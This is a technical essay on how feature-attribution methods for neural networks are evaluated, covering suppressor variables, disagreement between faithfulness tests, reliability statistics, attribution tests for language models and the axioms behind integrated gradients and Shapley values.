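### Features that help without predicting the label

In other benchmarks, researchers still infer from the data what a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, tests methods on circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, so the background does not indicate the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, and the paper assumes that they use the shapes. It calls any attribution to the background "definitely an error".

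The accuracy shows that the networks get information from the shapes, but not that they use every pixel of a shape, since corners may be enough to recognise a triangle. It also doesn't show that they ignore the background, because a feature can be unrelated to the label and still improve a prediction.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain it with two measurements. In its simplest form, with all coefficients equal to 1, their example is

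x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n, y = s

where s is the signal to predict and n is independent noise. The second measurement contains only noise, so x₂ alone says nothing about y. But the noise also distorts x₁, and the model x₁ − x₂ removes it and predicts y perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, so the unrelated measurement counts as much as the informative one. If the second instrument recorded only a tenth of the noise, x₂ = n/10, its weight would be −10.

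Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in which x₁ is a blood marker for a disease, and men and women have different normal levels of it. A model can diagnose the disease better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees that sex has a large weight might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

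Suppose s = 1 and n = 2, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 3, so a deletion test would correctly show that the model depends on x₂. If s and n follow standard normal distributions, the interventional Shapley values are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The conditional values, which account for the dependence between features, are 1.25 and −0.25. The suppressor x₂ still receives a nonzero attribution because it becomes informative once x₁ is known.

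Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. They tested attribution methods on synthetic images with known suppressors and report that most could not distinguish the suppressors from the important features. One alternative, from earlier work by their co-author Stefan Haufe, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, this gives

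(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

so the suppressor gets no credit.

This is the right answer for someone who wants to know which measurements are related to the disease, but it describes the model wrongly, because x₂ changes the output as much as x₁ does. A map that puts weight on x₂ is correct about the model, so calling that weight a method error mistakenly judges the map by the data.

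Suppressors also weaken the other benchmarks that infer which features a model uses from which features are informative. The twelve uninformative features in the artificial dataset of Hooker and colleagues helped the original model cancel noise, so they were suppressors. In the bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues, a network that looks for a darkened centre may compare it with the edges of the picture. The edges alone contain no information about the random label, but they help to distinguish a darkened centre from a photograph that was already dark. A correct map would then give the centre less than 100% of the attribution. This could explain part of the gap between SHAP's 69% and a perfect score, but it can't explain maps that give the centre no more than an even spread would. Similarly, a network may compare the colours on both sides of a line to find the edge of a triangle in a *Where's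 Waldo?* scene.

### From built cases to ordinary networks

The method that ranks first on a built case may not be the best one for an ordinary network, since rankings already change between built cases. Gradients came first by a wide margin in the tables of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, but had no clear advantage on the same group's silhouettes. Gradients also scored almost perfectly on DiFull but only about as well as evenly spread attribution would on GridPG, even though both tests used the same kinds of networks and photographs.

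The model's architecture can affect a method's score as much as the data does. Rao and colleagues multiplied each pixel's value by its gradient and blurred the resulting map. Blurring greatly improved the GridPG scores for VGG11 but not for ResNet18. They suspected batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, because ResNet18 has it and their VGG11 did not. When they used a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped consistently. The improvement on the first VGG11 therefore did not predict the results for the other two networks.

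*AttributionLab* compares its results with maps of an ordinary VGG16 trained on ImageNet. There too, integrated gradients highlight different objects with different baselines, and LIME's maps change with how it divides the image. Zhang and colleagues say they can't be sure which pixels the VGG16 uses, so the comparison supports the claim that the causes of error carry over, but it can't show that the accuracy ranking does. A known cause is more useful to a developer than a rank because it suggests what to check on the new network.

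*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* introduces ARCC, a score that combines Rong and colleagues' ROAD test with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. ARCC agreed with the known attributions better than any other score on the drawn shapes, and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. The paper then uses ARCC to judge maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where the right attributions are unknown. Of ten standard methods, DeepLIFT scored highest on VGG11, at 0.54, and lowest on the transformer Swin-Tiny, at 0.07. DeepLIFT may be much less accurate for the transformer, or ARCC may work differently there, and the ImageNet results can't distinguish between these explanations.

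Zhou and colleagues suggest that before examining a real network, developers train one that must use a known feature and check whether the planned method highlights it. This test can use the same architecture and the same kind of images as the real network, which makes it more relevant than a test on bird drawings would be for a network that reads X-rays. If the method misses a hospital tag that the developer added to the images, there is little reason to trust it to reveal a real one.

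A method's success is harder to generalise than its failure. In their experiments, SHAP's performance depended strongly on the planted change, so finding a watermark is weak evidence that a method would find a blur. The random labels that establish the right attribution also remove the original task. Training on them doesn't reward a network for learning about joints or tumours, while the network in the hospital may combine those features with the tag.

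## Do different tests agree on which method is best?

A tester can run several tests on an ordinary network and see whether they favour the same attribution method, even though the correct attribution map is unknown. Agreement would be some evidence for that method, although tests that share a fault could also agree.

Different tests often rank different methods first. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) computed four attribution maps for one photograph and one network, EfficientNet-B0, in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*. Guided Integrated Gradients scored best on the deletion test, and Blur Integrated Gradients scored best on the insertion test. The guided variant of integrated gradients uses the network to adapt the path from the baseline to the photograph, and the blur variant replaces the black baseline with a blurred copy of the photograph.

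Tests may give conflicting rankings of feature-attribution methods because they measure the same quantity poorly, or because they accurately measure different quantities that people call faithfulness. In the first case, better procedures should bring the rankings closer together. In the second, the rankings could conflict even if every measurement were exact.

### A random map as a minimum check

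Nieradzik and colleagues also averaged the scores of 14 attribution methods over 15 combinations of a network and an image collection. They added two maps that should do badly, one of random numbers and one from an edge detector.

Besides deletion and insertion, they used a test of their own. It shifts every colour value in the image by one step out of 255, in the direction that should most increase the network's error. It then undoes the shift, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and measures the area under the probability curve. The table gives some of the averages. Low values count as good for deletion and high values for the other two tests.

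| Map | Deletion | Insertion into a blurred image | One-step shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReciproCAM | 0.273 | 0.794 | 0.495 |
| Gradient | 0.293 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Random numbers | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.786 | 0.477 |

A random map scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion. The difference is small compared with the variation between combinations, but the random map came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations on deletion, compared with 12 on insertion into a blurred image and all 15 on the one-step shift. A random map contains no information about the network, so a test that can't reliably place it last is a poor measure of faithfulness under any definition.

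The other two columns disagree in a different way. Plain gradients came second of the 14 methods on the one-step shift and last on insertion, although random numbers scored well below them on both tests. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, such as the one-step shift, whereas insertion starts from a heavily altered image. Both tests may therefore measure something real, and the result resembles Ju and colleagues' finding that each method did best on the test most like itself.

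Nieradzik and colleagues also compared the rankings from different combinations using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.24 for deletion, 0.43 for insertion into a blurred image and 0.47 for the one-step shift. They count high consistency as a strength, but a test can be consistent because it always favours one family of methods, and rankings may differ because a method is more accurate for some networks than for others.

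### Reliability statistics from psychology

Psychologists often have no true value to compare a test result with, so they use statistics to check whether the results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied these statistics to tests of attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images using gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers) and an edge detector.

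They scored the maps with three tests:

- AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, where a high value is good
- AOPC with the least important pixels removed first, where a low value is good
- a correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output when only that pixel changes, estimated from 100 pixels

They ran each test with two fillers, the average colour and random colours.

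To find out whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that a test ranks the methods the same way on every image, and an α of 0 means that its rankings are no more alike than random ones. With two methods and many images, α is about (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the test puts the same method first. An α of 0.48 would then mean that the same method comes first on 85% of images, and an α of 0.13 that it does so on 68%.

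Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for replacing the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. Leaving out the edge detector, which was consistently ranked low, reduced this to 0.37. The single-pixel correlation reached at most 0.18.

The average scores were precise because they covered 10,000 images, but they were little help in predicting which method would do best on the next image, which is what a doctor with one X-ray needs to know.

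α can be low even when a test isn't noisy, because SHAP may describe the network better on some images and gradients on others. But without the edge detector, changing the filler to random colours lowered α from 0.37 to 0.13. The network, images and maps stayed the same, so the extra inconsistency came from the test. When the least important pixels were removed first, random colours raised α slightly, which Tomsett and colleagues found hard to explain.

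Changing the order in which pixels were removed nearly reversed the ranking of methods. With the average colour as filler, gradients multiplied by the input did best when the most important pixels were removed first and worst when the least important were removed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the second case, although an edge detector doesn't use the network. Mask leakage can't explain the change in ranking, because nobody retrained a network.

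Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over these areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, two of the methods give some pixels negative scores. Removing those pixels first should raise the class score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the class score on those images had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, both methods did better than removing pixels in a random order.

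Both causes are flaws in the measurement, but the two orders of removal could disagree even without them, because one checks the top of a map's ranking and the other checks the bottom. A map can identify the most important pixels correctly and still put the unimportant ones in the wrong order. Gevaert and colleagues classify tests by which part of the map they check, and list infidelity among those that check the whole map.

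Tomsett and colleagues then checked, for one attribution method at a time, whether different tests gave high scores to the same images. Scores from the two fillers agreed fairly well when the test replaced the most important pixels first, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. Scores from the single-pixel correlation and AOPC agreed much less, with rank correlations of 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the tests were not necessarily measuring the same concept. Gevaert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more tests and eight datasets.

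However, we would also expect a correlation near zero if one of the tests were mostly noise. Noise lowers the correlation between two measurements even when they measure the same quantity, and a test that changes one pixel may be noisy because the change may hardly affect the output. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are very hard to separate because the scores depend on the model, the attribution method and the test together. Sundararajan and colleagues described this difficulty in 2017 for evaluating attribution methods, and it also applies to evaluating the tests themselves.

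The experiment used one small network and one dataset, and it shows only that such tests can be unreliable. Later work has reused the approach. For example, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of these reliability checks to new measures.

### Testing the tests

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned this kind of check into a general procedure called MetaQuantus:

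1. Use the test to score several attribution methods on a set of images.
2. Add noise to the images or to the network's weights, too weak to change the predicted class. Compute the maps and scores again. The scores and the ranking of the methods should stay about the same.
3. Add noise strong enough to change the predicted class. The scores should now be clearly different, and worse.
4. Express the results as four numbers between 0 and 1 and average them. Two describe how the scores changed as a group, and two describe how the rankings changed.

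On ImageNet, the deletion test got 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which resembles Sensitivity-N and also removes random sets of pixels, got 0.480.

The results for weak noise explain much of this gap. About 71% of the positions in the ranking of three attribution methods stayed the same under the deletion test, but only 33% to 34% did under faithfulness correlation. Shuffling three methods at random would leave 33% in place on average, so faithfulness correlation's rankings on individual images were no more stable than chance. The random choice of pixels may be partly responsible, but the result is still strong evidence that these rankings are noisy.

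None of the ten tests in the study reached the maximum of 1, but even a very good test would usually fall short of it. This is because one of the four numbers is an average p-value, which is about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance.

A high result in MetaQuantus doesn't show that a test measures faithfulness. For example, a test could multiply the network's confidence in its original class by 3 for SmoothGrad, 2 for gradients and 1 for Grad-CAM. Weak noise would hardly change the scores and would leave the ranking the same. Strong noise would lower the confidence and therefore every score. The test would do well in MetaQuantus even though it doesn't use the attribution maps.

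Hedström and colleagues accept that, without known attributions, they can examine a test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) but not its validity (whether it measures the intended property). An unreliable test can't be valid, so MetaQuantus can give grounds for rejecting a test but not for trusting one.

### Unequal deletions in language models

A test can also be biased in a way that repeating it would not reveal. Some tests for language models use each word's attribution score as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with that probability, and soft comprehensiveness removes it with that probability. The tester then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change, relative to the change when every word is blank. High values count as good on both tests.

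Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words. They measured this on film reviews with Llama 3.1, a model that writes text one token at a time. Grad-ELLM in the table is their own method and combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks each word's internal representation and measures the effect.

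| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most text, which made it easier to preserve the prediction.

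Their correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each map so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. In a made-up example, one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second keeps 1.58. For π = 0.6, α is 1 for the first method and ½ for the second, which makes their scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

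After the correction, random scores fell from second place to last for soft sufficiency on the film reviews. They also came last on the same test and reviews with Mistral, another language model. The original ranking was therefore partly a measurement error.

Other disagreements remained. Over five datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged best on comprehensiveness with both models, but no method clearly led on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many model layers it combines based on its results on these same measures.

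They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion, which remove or restore the same number of words for every method. With Llama, Value Zeroing had the best average for deletion and DeepLIFT had the best for insertion, a difference that unequal deletions can't explain.

After the correction, most methods in one set of curves for short film-review sentences beat random scores only when π was about 0.5 or higher. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order or whether removing too much text left the model without enough context to do the task, because both would produce the same result.

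### A reversal without measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues describe a test by three choices the tester makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They rewrote eight existing tests in these terms, including the following four.

| Test | Altered inputs | A good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
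| Infidelity | copies with random changes | the change in score that the map predicted | average |
| AOPC | top-ranked features removed, in growing numbers | a large fall | average |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | a large fall | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the selected features kept | a small fall | one comparison |

They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With just two features present, the scores are:

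- 1 for features 1 and 2
- 7 for features 2 and 3
- 6 for features 3 and 4
- 5 for features 1 and 4

There are three candidate maps for explaining the score of 20. Infidelity compares each map with the four falls in score caused by perturbing one feature at a time, while the other two tests use only each map's two highest-ranked features.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
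|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Map A exactly predicts how much the score falls when any single feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features gives a score of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three maps. Removing those two leaves features 3 and 4, which give a score of 6, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14, also the worst. Map B scores best on sufficiency and map C on comprehensiveness.

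The tests disagree because they measure different quantities. Noise and perturbation artifacts cannot explain the disagreement, because all these numbers are exact and every combination of features is a legitimate input. Deletion and insertion disagreed about maps of o·b and max(o, b) because they, too, measure different quantities.

The example proves that reversals can happen without error, but it does not show that most reversals in practice happen this way. Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests differ mostly in choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. They also allow that tests can differ in how they measure one agreed quantity, and say that the choice of filler could be either kind of difference. The two fillers used by Tomsett and colleagues, average and random colours, look more like two imperfect ways of measuring one quantity, since both are meant to make a pixel absent and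 their results correlated fairly well.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

If two tests measure different quantities, measuring more precisely will not settle which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues say the choice depends on what the explanation is for, and they apply this to the notices US lenders send to rejected applicants.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in a notice. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries.

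However, correcting either the credit history or the use of credit alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. A test that replaces one factor at a time would therefore select these two instead. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Both calculations are correct. Shapley values divide responsibility for the score without counting the joint effect twice, while single replacements show which correction would help most. The law doesn't specify how to treat joint effects. One purpose of the notices is to help applicants find errors, and Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a point against the Shapley ranking.

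They don't conclude that single replacements are always better. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with max(o, b), single replacements credit neither.

Choosing a purpose can settle which quantity to measure, but the measurement may still be inaccurate because replacing one factor can cause a perturbation artifact.

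## Can axioms replace testing?

A proof about an attribution method requires no altered inputs, so perturbation artifacts cannot distort it. This is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017, which are properties that an attribution method should have for every model and every input. Sarpong and Commey also compare methods by the axioms they satisfy, because a proof that a method has some property holds for any dataset or network.

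### Finding a method error by proof

The sensitivity axiom covers cases where the input and the baseline differ in only one feature. If the model's outputs for the two also differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients break this axiom, as a model with a single feature shows:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In a model with one feature, x, the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so a score based on that gradient gives the feature no credit. Integrated gradients give the correct score of 1, because the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, and 2 × ½ = 1.

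If the score is meant to explain the rise from the baseline, the gradient's score of 0 is an error. That error must come from the method, because we know the whole formula of this model and nobody has altered any data. If the score is meant to show what happens when x increases slightly from 2, 0 is correct.

Implementation invariance requires two networks to have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, however they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break this axiom, using two networks:

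f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Their outputs always agree. At the input (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. We can work out the DeepLIFT scores by following these changes back through each network:

- In f, the value inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1. The features contribute 3 and −1 to that rise. The output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions to 1.5 and −0.5.
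- In g, the inner value rises from 0 to 1, as much as the output, so the contributions of 2 and −1 stay as they are.

Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. A deletion test would not detect DeepLIFT's inconsistency, because x₁ ranks first in both of its maps.

Four more axioms complete the list:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. (The 2017 paper calls this Sensitivity(b).)
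- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

The dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model does not use get no credit, rules out a faulty method that the weight-scrambling test missed. That method swaps the scores of the hospital tag and the knee joint, so for a model that uses only the tag, it gives all the credit to the joint. Conditional Shapley values also violate this axiom.

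Developers can also use completeness to check their software. If the approximated integrated gradients don't add up to the right total, Sundararajan and colleagues advise computing the gradient at more steps along the path. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

They also used integrated gradients to find a fault in a chemistry network. They suspected a problem because several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They confirmed that the model was at fault by examining its architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

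### Do the axioms single out one method?

If only one method satisfied all the axioms, nobody would need a test to choose between methods. The 2017 paper argues for integrated gradients in this way, starting from a larger family called path methods. A path method follows a curve γ from the baseline to the input and adds up the change in output that comes from each feature's movement:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂γᵢ] × [dγᵢ / dt] dt

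Integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line as its path. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim is false. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem covers only paths on which each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing. But a network's output can fall when a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Methods that use paths that double back then also satisfy the four axioms.

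For the model o·b from the two-feature example, suppose a path goes once around the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). On the loop, b's score gains 1 because b rises while o is 1, and o's score loses 1 because o falls while b is 1. The straight part adds ½ to each score, so the butterfly ends with −½ and the leaf with 1½. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the butterfly's is negative even though adding a butterfly never lowers this model's output.

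Symmetry rules out this path but not every alternative. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes a counterexample by Lerma and Lucas to the second claim. It uses paths that are straight when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, but bend otherwise. These paths satisfy symmetry because the axiom applies only when those values are equal.

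Further axioms can repair both claims. Lundstrom and colleagues also require that no score be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that follow a steady path, and weighted averages of such methods. This family includes both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

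Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out integrated gradients among methods that use one steady path by requiring symmetry and scores that do not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Another of their proofs requires scores to be proportional to the feature values whenever the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that this requirement seems more natural for dividing a return among investors than for explaining a network, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

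Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged that Shapley values satisfy their axioms too, because their uniqueness claim covers only methods that use one path. For the model min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, and the two methods divide the credit differently:

- **Integrated gradients:** x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path, so only x₁ affects the output there. The scores are 1 and 0.
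- **Shapley values:** whichever feature arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 1. The scores are ½ and ½.

They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. A test can't decide between them either. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 doesn't change the output, which fits x₂'s score of 0, but setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1, which doesn't fit that score.

Integrated gradients can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. For min(x₁, x₂), x₁ gets all the credit at the input (1, 1.01), and x₂ gets it all at (1.01, 1). For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the scores do not exist, because the gradient is undefined everywhere on the path. This function is the model max(o, b) from the two-feature example, so integrated gradients have no map for one of the example's four models.

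### The choice of baseline

The axioms also don't determine the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives a near-zero model output. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself. If someone slightly altered a photograph of a microscope so that the network gave "elephant" a score of zero, attributions relative to that photograph could reflect the alteration.

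A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. The black image may give cleaner heatmaps, which is a reason to prefer it for display but not evidence that its scores are more accurate. But Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black image, black pixels get no credit even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour.

In an invented example, a model computes F = (1 − x₁) × x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of a bird and x₂ is the brightness of the sky. A photograph of a black bird against a white sky is (0, 1), and the model outputs 1. It outputs 0 for both an all-black and an all-white image, so either could serve as a baseline.

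| Baseline | Score of the bird | Score of the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy completeness, and Shapley values give the same scores as integrated gradients. A developer using the black baseline might conclude that the model has learned to use the sky as a shortcut, while a developer using the white baseline would see nothing wrong. The model needs both a dark bird and a bright sky. Lundstrom and colleagues mention averaging the black and white results as a remedy, which gives ½ each here, but no axiom requires averaging.

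### Unfamiliar inputs on the path

The inputs along the path from the baseline to the photograph can also be unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this problem for Shapley values, which mix parts of the photograph with parts of the baseline, and speculate that it could cause artifacts. But it can also affect integrated gradients. With a black baseline, the inputs along the path are darkened copies of the photograph, and most of them may be unlike any image in the training data.

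To see the effect, let o and b in the two-feature example take values between 0 and 1, which stand for a faded butterfly and a faded leaf. Consider the model

G(o, b) = o × [1 − 3b(1 − b)]

When b is 0 or 1, the bracket equals 1, so on every photograph without fading, G gives the same output as model o. Adding or removing a leaf makes no difference. But integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) use the faded images on the diagonal:

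score of b = ∫₀¹ −3α(1 − 2α) dα = ½

score of o = ∫₀¹ [1 − 3α(1 − α)] dα = ½

The leaf gets half the credit only because of how the model treats half-faded leaves. The map is correct by the definition of integrated gradients and satisfies completeness. The dummy axiom doesn't apply, because G depends on b for some inputs. For someone who wants to know whether a real leaf matters, the leaf's score is a perturbation artifact, and it is in the map before any test is run.

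Axioms also don't predict how a method will do in a test. Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, but it did no better than a random ranking in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues. Both can be true because no axiom concerns the accuracy of a retrained network.

### Questions that complete and linear methods cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that completeness and linearity can make a method uninformative about some questions. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to a small amount δ. For example, would a slightly higher income raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan? The user must decide between two possible answers after seeing only the attributions. The theorem has three conditions:

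1. The attribution method is complete and linear. For linearity, it is enough that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
2. The feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the interval of width δ on either side.
3. The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

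Under these conditions, any rule for reading the map satisfies

P(correct if the output rises) + P(correct if the output falls) ≤ 1

where each probability is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. We can do this with one feature, a baseline of 0, an input of 0.5 and δ = 0.1:

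- **Rising model:** F(x) = x.
- **Falling model:** F(x) = 1 − x from 0.4 to 0.6, and a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.4.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. But raising x to 0.6 increases the first model's output to 0.6 and lowers the second's to 0.4. If there are more features, neither model has to depend on them, and linearity reduces the problem to this one.

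The same construction can give a score of zero to a feature that matters. If F(x) = x near the input but the output is 0.5 at both the input and the baseline, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore criticise a study of clinical trials for interpreting Shapley values close to zero as showing that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often real maps are misleading. It also doesn't cover very simple models, such as linear ones, or conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the latter. They prove that for one simple family of curved models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for the output at least a quarter of the time.

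They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they ran the network on 20 values of each feature, within 10% of the feature's range on either side of its original value.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The questions concern small changes, which favours methods based on the model's behaviour near the input. A gradient violates the sensitivity axiom in the ReLU example, but it is the right tool for measuring the effect of a sufficiently small change.

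Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on suitable inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. They prove that running the model on n random values can detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

without raising false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92% for one feature. For ten features that may change together, such as the pixels of a small watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed for a probability above 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user still has to know which few to examine.

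### Later arguments about the axioms

Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the proof of the impossibility theorem uses those properties to show what their scores leave out. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which means that different models fit the data about equally well. For example, a faithful ranking puts the butterfly first for one of models o and b and the leaf first for the other. Any ranking that stays the same for both is therefore wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. This limits how well a single ranking can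 describe a group of models but doesn't prevent an accurate map of a single model.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, its scores for a smooth model are

∇F(x₀) × (x − x′) + remainder

where x₀ is any chosen point and the multiplication is feature by feature. If small changes in the model can't cause large jumps in the scores, the remainder is limited by how curved the model is. For a linear model it is zero, so all such methods agree. They suggest that known problems of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as marking edges, might therefore carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

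For a strongly curved network, however, the limit on the remainder can be too large to guarantee that the methods agree. The axioms therefore determine the scores mainly for nearly linear models, where the methods would differ little anyway, and allow the most variation for the models that people need attribution methods to explain.

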